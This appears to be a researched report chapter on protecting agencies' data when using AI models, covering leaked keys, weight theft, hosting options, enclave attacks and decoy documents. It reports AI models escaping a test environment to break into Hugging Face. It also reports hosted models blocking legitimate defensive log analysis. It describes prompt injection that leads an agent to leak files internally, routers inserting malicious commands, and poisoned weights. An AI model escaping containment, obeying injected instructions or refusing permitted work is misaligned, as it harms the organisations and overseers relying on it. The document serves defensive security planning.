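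The copy does not have to be exact, because attacks can carry over between models, as some did in the agent-hijacking competition. But it is probably less useful for rehearsing jailbreaks. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on the copy may fail on the original. To avoid this, the adversary would have to collect many of the original's refusals and train the copy on them too.

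An adversary often doesn't need distillation. If the agency uses a model whose weights are public, the adversary can download it. If the agency uses a commercial model, the adversary can practise attacks on it directly, although the provider may notice. A distilled copy is most valuable when the agency has fine-tuned a private model that outsiders can't reach.

To imitate a private model, the adversary needs a set of prompts and the model's answers to them. An employee who saved 40 answers each working day, along with their prompts, would have about 10,000 pairs after a year. An intruder could collect that many much faster by stealing stored conversations, since the 30-day log in the earlier example held about 15,000 prompts. Losing this material would be serious even if the adversary never built the copy, because it would show which questions the agency asks and how its model responds.

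The agency can limit how many requests each account makes and keep its logs for a shorter time. Replacing or retraining the model would make an existing copy less accurate, but an attack that exploits a weakness common to many models might still work.

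## Access controls: keys, accounts, document permissions and model weights

An adversary with a working login to the agency's private model can use it directly, without having to imitate it. Services try to prevent this with two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and it fails if a stranger can log in with an analyst's stolen password. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. If a correctly identified junior analyst can open a file meant only for the director, authorisation has failed.

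### Leaked keys

Staff usually log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, but a program that sends prompts through an API often needs only a key. Some keys authorise more than sending prompts, so a thief with one may be able to download uploaded files and stored answers, or query a private fine-tuned model.

Most leaks are accidents, as when a programmer writes a key into a file while testing and later publishes the file on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. For its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, the security firm Wiz searched for such secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It found verified secrets on GitHub from 65% of the companies with a presence there, which was all but a few of the 50.

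Wiz also searched places that most scans miss, including earlier versions of files, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on the site. Another had 60 public projects and no leak that Wiz could find, so even companies that publish a lot of code can evidently prevent leaks.

The 65% counts any verified secret, however minor, but some of the leaks were serious. At one unnamed company, a single leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, anyone with the leaked keys could list the organisation's members, which would help an attacker deceive them. LangChain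 fixed its leak promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not reach them or got no reply.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, counted about 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, put the rise in leaked credentials for AI services at 81% in a year. Use of those services was also growing quickly, so the rise doesn't show that programmers had become more careless.

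Some thieves sell the access they steal. In a US lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of collecting its customers' exposed credentials, using them to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, and reselling the access. The group allegedly also gave buyers instructions for making images that the safeguards should have blocked. If someone resold an agency's key, the buyers' prompts would appear in the provider's records under the agency's name, and the provider might suspend the account while staff were relying on it.

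Strangers tried Permiso's deliberately leaked key within minutes, so a monthly review of keys would be much too slow. The agency would do better to make leaked keys useless by restricting each key to one task, having it expire within hours, and asking the provider to accept it only from the agency's own network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at cyberattacks for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, explains that the project was meant to limit misuse by keeping the model in secure partner and vendor environments.

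Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. According to both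 accounts, the group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The statement is consistent with the press account but doesn't confirm its details. None of these reports suggests that the group copied the weights. The group sent prompts to a model running on computers it didn't control, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route.

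If the press account is right, authentication probably worked, because a contractor used a genuine login. The failure was more likely in authorisation, since the login apparently gave access to a model the contractor had no permission to use, and the group only had to guess its location. A service should refuse an unapproved account even when the person using it knows where the model is. Monitoring also seems to have failed, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published.

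David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports his claim. If 3,000 people had access and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misusing or losing it, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000). Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum group got in.

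An agency that buys a restricted model is exposed in the same way through its supplier's contractors. It should ask which outside companies can reach its model and logs, and whether each contractor's login opens only the systems that person works on. It should also find out what information its suppliers' own suppliers have, because in the Mythos case, information stolen from one company apparently helped people get into another company's systems.

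### Identity checks and country restrictions

Providers restrict who can open an account. They may check a phone number, a payment card or company documents, and block connections from certain countries. These checks apply to the account holder and the connection, so a reseller who passes them can send requests on behalf of customers who would fail them.

The Chinese distillation campaigns that Anthropic described show how hard such customers are to spot. Their 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Other developers probably have the same problem. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. If the agencies are right, none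 of the four developers kept these firms out.

Country restrictions still stop casual users and make access more expensive for everyone else. But an agency should assume that a foreign intelligence service can use any model on general sale. Opening an account does not alone let the intelligence service read the agency's documents.

The agency can do much better with its own accounts, because it knows who its staff are. If staff reach the model through the agency's central login system, access ends when the personnel office closes someone's account. API keys often bypass that system, so a contractor who creates a key in March and leaves in June may still be able to use it in September unless someone cancels it.

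### Documents an assistant can find

The authorisation failures an agency is most likely to face day to day involve its own staff. To set up retrieval, the agency gives an indexing program permission to read its files. The program cuts each file into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores both in an index. The index therefore holds passages from every file the program could read, including many that a given analyst is not allowed to see. When an analyst asks a question, the application converts the question the same way and copies the passages with the most similar numbers into the prompt.

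Sometimes the assistant shows an analyst a file they shouldn't see because the file's permissions were already too loose. Suppose a manager shared a folder of disciplinary records with the whole agency in 2019 because it was quicker than listing names. Few people would have found the folder without already knowing it existed. With the assistant running, anyone who asks about complaints against a colleague may get an answer from it. If 0.5% of the agency's 20,000 reports are shared too widely, 100 reports are exposed. In November 2024, Business Insider reported that Microsoft's Copilot had let some customers' employees see executives' emails and personnel documents for this reason.

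An assistant can also reveal files whose permissions are set correctly if its search index ignores those permissions or is out of date. In February 2025, Lasso Security reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still answer questions from Bing's stored copies of public GitHub projects after their owners had made the projects private. Lasso found more than 20,000 affected projects from over 16,000 organisations. Bing indexes the public web, but an agency's own index can fail in the same way if someone restricts a report on Monday and the index doesn't update until Friday.

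The remedy is to check permissions at query time. After the analyst asks a question, the application finds likely passages and checks the original file system to see whether the analyst can currently open each source file. It discards passages from files the analyst can't open before it builds the prompt, so the model never receives the restricted text and can't reveal it.

Checking permissions only after the search can leave out useful passages that the analyst is allowed to see. If the application retrieves the ten closest passages and eight are off limits, the answer draws on only two, even if the eleventh and twelfth are useful and permitted. A better design uses stored permissions to narrow the search, then checks the live permissions of the few passages it selects. The agency also has to check permissions on saved answers and summaries, which can contain restricted text long after someone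 has corrected the permissions on the source.

Checking permissions at query time doesn't protect the folder from 2019, because its permissions let everyone open it. The agency has to find and correct such permissions before it switches the assistant on. It can start by reviewing files open to all staff, then log in as a junior employee and ask the assistant about salaries, investigations and informants.

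Sensitivity labels can also protect confidential material, but software can fail to enforce them. In early 2026, Microsoft fixed a fault that had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders, despite rules that should have excluded them. The consequences were limited because users saw only their own messages.

### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

The agency can cancel a stolen key in minutes and correct a file's permissions in seconds, but a developer can't revoke stolen weights. A thief can make any number of copies, and deleting the original doesn't affect them. In its study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explains that the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its design, which they may be able to infer from the weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly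 $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Theft of a model's weights also removes every control that depends on the interface. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic was able to detect and ban people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development because Claude runs on a system Anthropic oversees. A thief running a stolen copy would be outside that system. Safeguards on a stolen model would be as weak as those on models with public weights, which Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described to CBS News as "effectively meaningless".

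RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023, and those of a model by the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given copies to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. As in the Mythos case, the weak point was someone the developer or its partners had given access to.

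No one has publicly confirmed the theft of a flagship model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but this is only modest reassurance. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and security officials told its researchers that victims and governments never disclose most of the state attacks they know about.

An agency's own model may be easier to steal than a commercial one. RAND treats the terabyte size of frontier models as a help to defenders because copying that much data is slow and conspicuous. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. If the agency used LoRA, the additional weights might be small enough to email, and they could still contain sensitive details from the training data, such as an informant's telephone number.

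### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting out-of-date software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
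| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
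| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

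Experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, which gives defenders much more time to notice. But that connection could carry only about 600 plain-text answers at once, assuming each streams 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token. A service with millions of customers needs far more capacity, which helps explain why some experts thought the limits would seriously harm legitimate use.

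### What developers say about their security

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, so its "ASL-3" is not the same as RAND's SL3. In May 2025, it announced that it had applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers the standard covers, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorist organisations and Anthropic's own employees. These are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. The standard also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that devise new methods of attack. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need protection later against theft by state-level adversaries.

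The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels based on RAND's for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Recommending those levels does not mean Google had reached them. Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's statement from the company's published policies.

In a July 2026 study of how to protect the research ideas behind models, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for its lower security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turned SL3 into 262 specific controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months, so a developer that has not reached SL3 can no longer easily blame a lack of detailed guidance. Neither study certifies any company.

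SL5 remains a long way off. The most detailed plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would place systems that handle the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network and physically limit how fast data can leave. Its listed contributors include security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is fairly good evidence that neither company considers the problem solved.

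The draft also identifies gaps that developers can't close alone. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to protect the model in memory, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

An air-gapped network can't receive prompts from the internet, so a model that customers reach through an ordinary API does not meet the draft standard, however good its developer's physical security is. RAND called for more research into how a developer could serve customers at SL5. An agency choosing a hosted model learns most by asking which attackers the provider's security standard does not cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 list omits states that devise new methods for a particular target, which are the attackers a defence agency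 has most reason to expect.

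## What each hosting arrangement protects against

An agency also decides who runs its model and where, which determines how many outside organisations handle its text. Six arrangements cover most of what it could buy or build.

With a consumer account, the company behind the chatbot runs the model on its standard terms. Its systems and some of its staff can access prompts, and it may train on them unless the analyst opts out.

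Under a business contract with zero data retention, the same company usually runs the same models but promises not to store the text. An intruder on its servers can still read prompts during processing.

Both a router's operator and the provider it picks for each request can read the prompts sent through it. A router can also change the replies. Risky Bulletin reports that nine of the 428 routers tested inserted malicious commands into replies, which is especially dangerous for a coding agent that runs the commands it receives.

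In a dedicated government cloud, a commercial company runs computers reserved for government customers, usually in separate data centres with vetted staff. Governments accredit these clouds for particular kinds of information. The company has fewer administrators for these clouds, but they may still be able to read prompts.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. The agency can run it on its own machines, so no outside company needs to receive the prompts. The agency's administrators can still read the prompts, as can anyone who breaks into those machines.

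In an air-gapped installation, the agency's administrators can still read prompts, and staff have to carry in new models, software updates and documents on physical media.

### The arrangements compared

The table compares each arrangement with a consumer account on its default settings. Training-data extraction here means that a stranger recovers the agency's prompts from a model trained on them. Weight theft means that someone steals a model the agency has fine-tuned.

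| Arrangement | Training-data extraction | Provider logs | Traffic analysis | Prompt injection | Stolen keys | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged: the agency has no model of its own here |
| Business contract with zero data retention | Reduced: little stored text to train on | Reduced: exceptions remain | Unchanged: messages look the same on the network | Unchanged | Reduced: fewer saved conversations to open | Unchanged: the provider has to store fine-tuned weights |
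| Router | Unchanged: each provider's policy applies | Unchanged: one more company can keep logs | Unchanged: the link from user to router is still visible | Unchanged: the router can also alter answers | Unchanged: one key opens many models | Unchanged |
| Dedicated government cloud | Reduced: the contract can forbid training | Reduced: fewer people can reach the logs | Reduced: private lines are harder to watch | Unchanged: the model still reads outside text | Reduced: keys can be limited to government networks | Reduced: fewer people can reach the servers |
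| Open-weight model on the agency's machines | Closed: prompts never reach a developer | Closed: there is no provider | Reduced: remote staff still send visible traffic | Unchanged, unless the agency blocks outgoing connections | Reduced: a key should not work from outside | Unchanged: the agency has to guard the files |
| Air-gapped installation | Closed: prompts never reach a developer | Closed: there is no provider | Closed: outsiders see no traffic | Reduced: text can't leave, but answers can be false | Reduced: a thief needs access to the site | Reduced: a thief has to carry the file out |

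The entries for the government cloud assume that the agency has paid for private lines, restricted its keys and negotiated a ban on training. Without these measures, several of the entries would be "unchanged".

A "closed" system is closed only to outsiders. An agency that hosts its own model keeps its prompts out of a provider's logs, but its own chat application may store every prompt. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its reports, anyone who can query the model can still try to extract the reports from it.

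Attackers can also breach a government network. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system that analysts used to study news reports, social media and other open sources. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the breach did not reach classified systems, so the separation between the networks apparently held. But one security specialist pointed out that a record of analysts' searches reveals the country's intelligence priorities. Prompts to an unclassified assistant would reveal much the same, even if every document it read were public.

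### What an air gap does not separate

An air gap stops a report from leaving over a network, but it doesn't separate the agency's fraud team from its terrorism team. If the agency trained one model on all the reports, or if its retrieval system ignores permissions, a fraud analyst can get terrorism material as easily as on an ordinary network.

Prompt injection can also move information between groups within an isolated network. Suppose the agency copies files from a seized laptop onto the network, and one of them contains hidden instructions. The instructions can't make an AI agent send a report to an outside server, but they could make it save a summary of the terrorism files in a folder that all staff can open.

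At a 2025 conference, Rich Harang of Nvidia told designers to assume that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it", according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). On an air-gapped network, the attacker is most likely a colleague, so the agency needs the same document permissions and separate models as it would on a connected network.

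### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to stop a server's operator from reading a prompt while the server processes it.

Confidential computing runs software in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor generates an encryption key that never leaves the chip and uses it to encrypt everything the software writes to the server's memory. It decrypts the data only when the data returns to the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.

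The customer also needs evidence that the enclave is genuine and is running the expected software. At startup, the processor calculates a hash of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The processor then signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer has certified. This signed statement is called an attestation. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the version it trusts.

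If both checks succeed, the customer's software can encrypt a fresh session key with a public key included in the attestation. The private half of that public key exists only inside the enclave, so only the enclave can decrypt the session key. The software then encrypts the prompt with the session key. The owner of a private model can protect its weights in the same way, by giving the host an encrypted file and releasing the key only to an enclave that passes the checks.

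0G (2026), a company that runs models on computers belonging to many independent operators, describes a live service built this way. It uses Intel processors with a protection called TDX and Nvidia H100 or H200 chips in their own protected mode. Each machine creates a signing key inside the enclave when it starts, and attestations from both chips tie that key to the hardware. The machine signs every answer, so a customer can check that it came from the enclave and was not changed on the way, which is not possible with an ordinary router.

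### Physical attacks on the hardware

Researchers showed that someone with access to the hardware could defeat the type of protection 0G uses. Five months later, 0G claimed that its design makes unauthorised access "physically impossible".

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's core.

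The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and writes each bit to one location in memory. An observer sees only two encrypted values recurring in some order, one for 0 and the other for 1. That leaves two possible keys, and the observer can try both.

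The researchers used this weakness to obtain attestation keys, in some cases "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. The customer's software would accept the signature and send prompts to a computer whose operator could read everything. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's protection.

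Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither planned a fix. Their chips were never designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded data centres and many employees who never touch a server. It is much less reassuring to a customer who distrusts the operator, because an operator has both the physical access and the control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. 0G's service relies on independent operators, so this problem is probably more serious there than at a large cloud company. A foreign government that could send people into a data centre would also have the access needed for the attack.

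Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated one of AMD's protections, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing encrypted data. It also lists a flaw Google found in AMD's processors in early 2025 that let attackers load malicious low-level code.

### A breach from inside the enclave

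An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the software that the enclave protects. NEAR AI, which sells confidential access to models, suffered such a breach in November 2026. The attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models, to run their own code on one server. On 8 November, they could have read requests while the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

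The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached the chat histories of 18 agents, which were on an older system outside the protected environment. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened any stored private conversations or any uploaded files.

The company said that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Attestation would not have revealed the problem in advance, because the server was running the version of SGLang that customers expected, and that version had the flaw. An agency that buys a confidential service should therefore ask how quickly the provider fixes its inference software, and whether customers' computers will then reject attestations from servers still running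 the old version.

### What self-hosting costs

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need to trust an outside host, but it has to buy the hardware and do the host's work itself. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chips hold 141 gigabytes each, so the agency would need at least eight to hold one copy, not counting the memory needed for prompts.

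#### Weaker models

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret. Galois argues in *Privacy vs Power* that research has concentrated on performance at the expense of uses that need privacy and independence. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on general tests, but the gap on an agency's own tasks may be larger or smaller.

The agency can measure the performance gap between closed and open models by giving both the same unrestricted tasks and having staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the closed model gets 90% of 200 tasks right and the open one 80%. The 95% margin of error on that ten-point difference is about seven points, so the closed model is very probably better, but a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

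A closed model may also refuse work that an open one will do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped the company work through more than 17,000 log entries, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Hugging Face says that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs left its systems.

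For ordinary work, however, a noticeably weaker assistant can undermine the reason for hosting it, because staff who find it frustrating may paste reports into a consumer chatbot instead. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the security company Cyberhaven in which 34.8% of what employees submitted to AI tools was sensitive. It also cites reports of senior officials uploading marked government documents to public versions of ChatGPT.

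#### Slower patches

A large provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, whereas an agency that hosts its own model has to learn of the flaw, test the new version and install it. An agency running SGLang would have had to do this after the NEAR AI breach. This can be a lot of work. ClawdBot, an assistant that people host themselves, averaged 1.5 newly listed flaws a day according to the security company Intruder, or 2.6 according to a later article about the same research.

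Air-gapped systems tend to receive patches last, because someone has to carry them in. Attackers on the internet can't reach the unpatched software directly, but an insider or a malicious file may be able to exploit it for longer.

#### Tampered files

One danger of a downloaded model is that the file may contain a program that runs when someone loads it. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link* reports that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 such models on Hugging Face. An agency can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store the weights without any code.

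Someone may also alter a model's weights. Researchers at Mithril Security changed the open model GPT-J so that it gave false answers to certain questions about history, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name PoisonGPT. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* says the altered model passed standard tests and behaved normally on most other subjects.

The agency can check that its copy of the model hasn't been changed by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. This doesn't show that the developer's original was harmless. With ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and check that the result is identical. This doesn't work for models, because two training runs with the same data and settings usually produce different weights.

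Altered weights still appear mainly in research demonstrations. Jaushin Lee, chief executive of Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026) that most current attacks target developers' working habits and the public code libraries they use. His company sells network protection, but recent cases support his claim. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that organisations use to run their own router. It stole credentials and, on some systems, copied every provider key LiteLLM had stored, according to TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. It was the second such attack on LiteLLM in 2026. An agency that had set up its own router to avoid trusting someone else's could have lost all its keys at once.

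#### The operator's own mistakes

Lee calls self-hosting "a false comfort" for organisations that assume it solves the security problem. Intruder searched public records for AI services reachable by anyone on the internet and found about a million. Many had no login because the software doesn't require one by default, according to The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026). One chatbot exposed a user's full conversation history. Outsiders could read the prompts and change what the agents did on more than 90 installations of agent-building software, some of them in government.

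The one million figure is the number of services Intruder could reach, not the number that were insecure. Intruder also sells tools for finding such weaknesses. Some kinds of exposure are rare. UpGuard found servers running the program llama.cpp that leaked users' prompts, but judged the overall risk low because there were so few.

Attackers look for these servers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists open self-hosted servers among the places where criminals get free use of a model without leaving a payment record. If a server is connected to company files, it could also expose those files. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute gives the theoretical example of an intruder asking for the drawings of a particular aircraft. An assistant with retrieval and no login would have no way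 to distinguish that intruder from an authorized user.

Even servers properly closed to outsiders can leak data between users. Researchers at Trail of Bits found a flaw called LeftoverLocals in some graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a conversation with a model. An agency whose fraud and counterterrorism teams share chips should install the chip makers' fixes or give each team separate hardware.

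### Testing Moore's advice

Moore, who ran the Dragos experiment, prefers that organisations self-host if they can manage it, despite the expense, and otherwise buy directly from a major provider.

His later findings support self-hosting. In a Reuters report published by The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, he identified MiniMax as the Chinese laboratory in Dragos's experiment. Someone or something opened the planted links when requests went to MiniMax's cloud, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models, so the leak came from the hosting, not the weights. An agency worried about a Chinese developer reading its prompts could avoid that by running the developer's model on its own isolated machines, but would still have to consider whether the model's answers were biased or deliberately false.

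The same findings show a limit to the advice about buying directly, because a customer who bought access from MiniMax would have sent prompts straight to the company whose systems opened the links. Choosing the country of the data centre was not enough either. Atlas Cloud had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' text out of China, but Moore said that one link sent to MiniMax appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat service, and that devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. An automatic security alert could have posted the link there, but the link would still have reached people in China.

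Dragos tested only outside services, so its experiment can't show how often self-hosted systems leak. Intruder's results suggest that many organisations would make serious mistakes if they self-hosted. Moore's advice to self-host is probably right for an agency with experienced security staff and enough restricted work to justify the hardware. A small office with one part-time administrator may be safer with a direct contract and zero data retention for its less sensitive work, and should keep its most restricted reports away from AI models.

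### Decoy documents

An agency may not notice when one of these protections fails. A decoy document, for example, is a false or specially marked file that reveals when someone has used it. Krebs on Security (2023) describes Word and Excel files that alert their owner when opened. The file usually contains a hidden link that the program tries to load. The alert never arrives if someone copies the text into a chatbot, or if the AI service extracts only the text from the file.

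Raz and colleagues designed decoys whose text carries the mark. One method replaces ordinary spaces with other characters that look identical. If one kind of space stands for 0 and another for 1, the gaps in a 65-word passage can hold a 64-digit binary number, enough to give every document its own identifier. Another method uses a small language model to write a false document whose word choices encode the identifier. The AI provider's software scans each prompt for these marks before the model reads it, and can block the prompt or warn the document's owner.

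In tests, the software recovered every identifier after ordinary copying and routine cleaning of the text. When the researchers deliberately tried to remove the marks, decoys that combined coded wording with compatible hidden characters still worked 97% of the time. With a badly chosen combination of marks, none worked. The software raised no false alarms. A thorough rewrite would presumably remove even the coded wording, because it replaces the words that carry the identifier.

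The main weakness is that the AI provider has to check for the marks, so a thief who analyses stolen reports with an open-weight model on their own computer would avoid the check. The agency could run the same software on its own gateway, which would catch staff who paste a marked report into an outside chatbot from an office computer, but not those who use a personal phone.

Decoys can also test the barriers between an agency's own teams, even on an air-gapped network. The agency could put a report about an invented informant with an unusual name in the terrorism archive, and have software search the assistant's answers for that name. If the name appears in an answer to a fraud analyst, the permissions have failed. If the agency fine-tunes a model on the archive, it should repeat the invented name there about as often as real informants' names appear, because a model may never reproduce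 a name it saw only once. The agency should also keep a list of decoys that senior staff can check, so that nobody investigates an invented person.

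## Commercial AI models in defence networks

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War in official announcements, has made commercial AI models available to its three million staff for unclassified work, including restricted reports. It has also arranged for developers to supply models for classified work.

### Networks and Impact Levels

Pentagon staff work on three main networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information and connects to the internet behind heavy security. SIPRNet carries classified information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes both classified networks as air-gapped.

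The Pentagon also sorts cloud services into four Impact Levels, based on the most sensitive information they may hold. DISA, the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, sets out these levels in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*.

| Impact Level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release, and some that needs little access control |
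| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

A national security system is one the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Level 5 covers information of up to "moderate" confidentiality, according to Microsoft, and an official responsible for the information decides whether it fits. Under US standards, "moderate" means disclosure could do serious harm, and "high" means it could do severe or catastrophic harm. Some unclassified documents, such as a list of informants, might therefore be too sensitive for a Level 5 service.

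DISA approves individual services, not companies, so the approval of a military version of ChatGPT doesn't extend to the ordinary one. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) shows what an assessment examines, including where the provider stores military data and under which country's laws, how it separates that data from other customers', and what it may use the data for. The guide also covers checks on the provider's staff, penetration tests, continuous monitoring and the destruction of data when a contract ends.

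The military customer is responsible for much of the security that the provider does not handle. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the provider of a finished application secures the hardware, the operating system and the application itself, while the customer sets the rules for its use. Each part of the Pentagon also decides which data to put in an outside cloud. DISA states that it does not guarantee that a system will be completely secure, even with all the specified settings.

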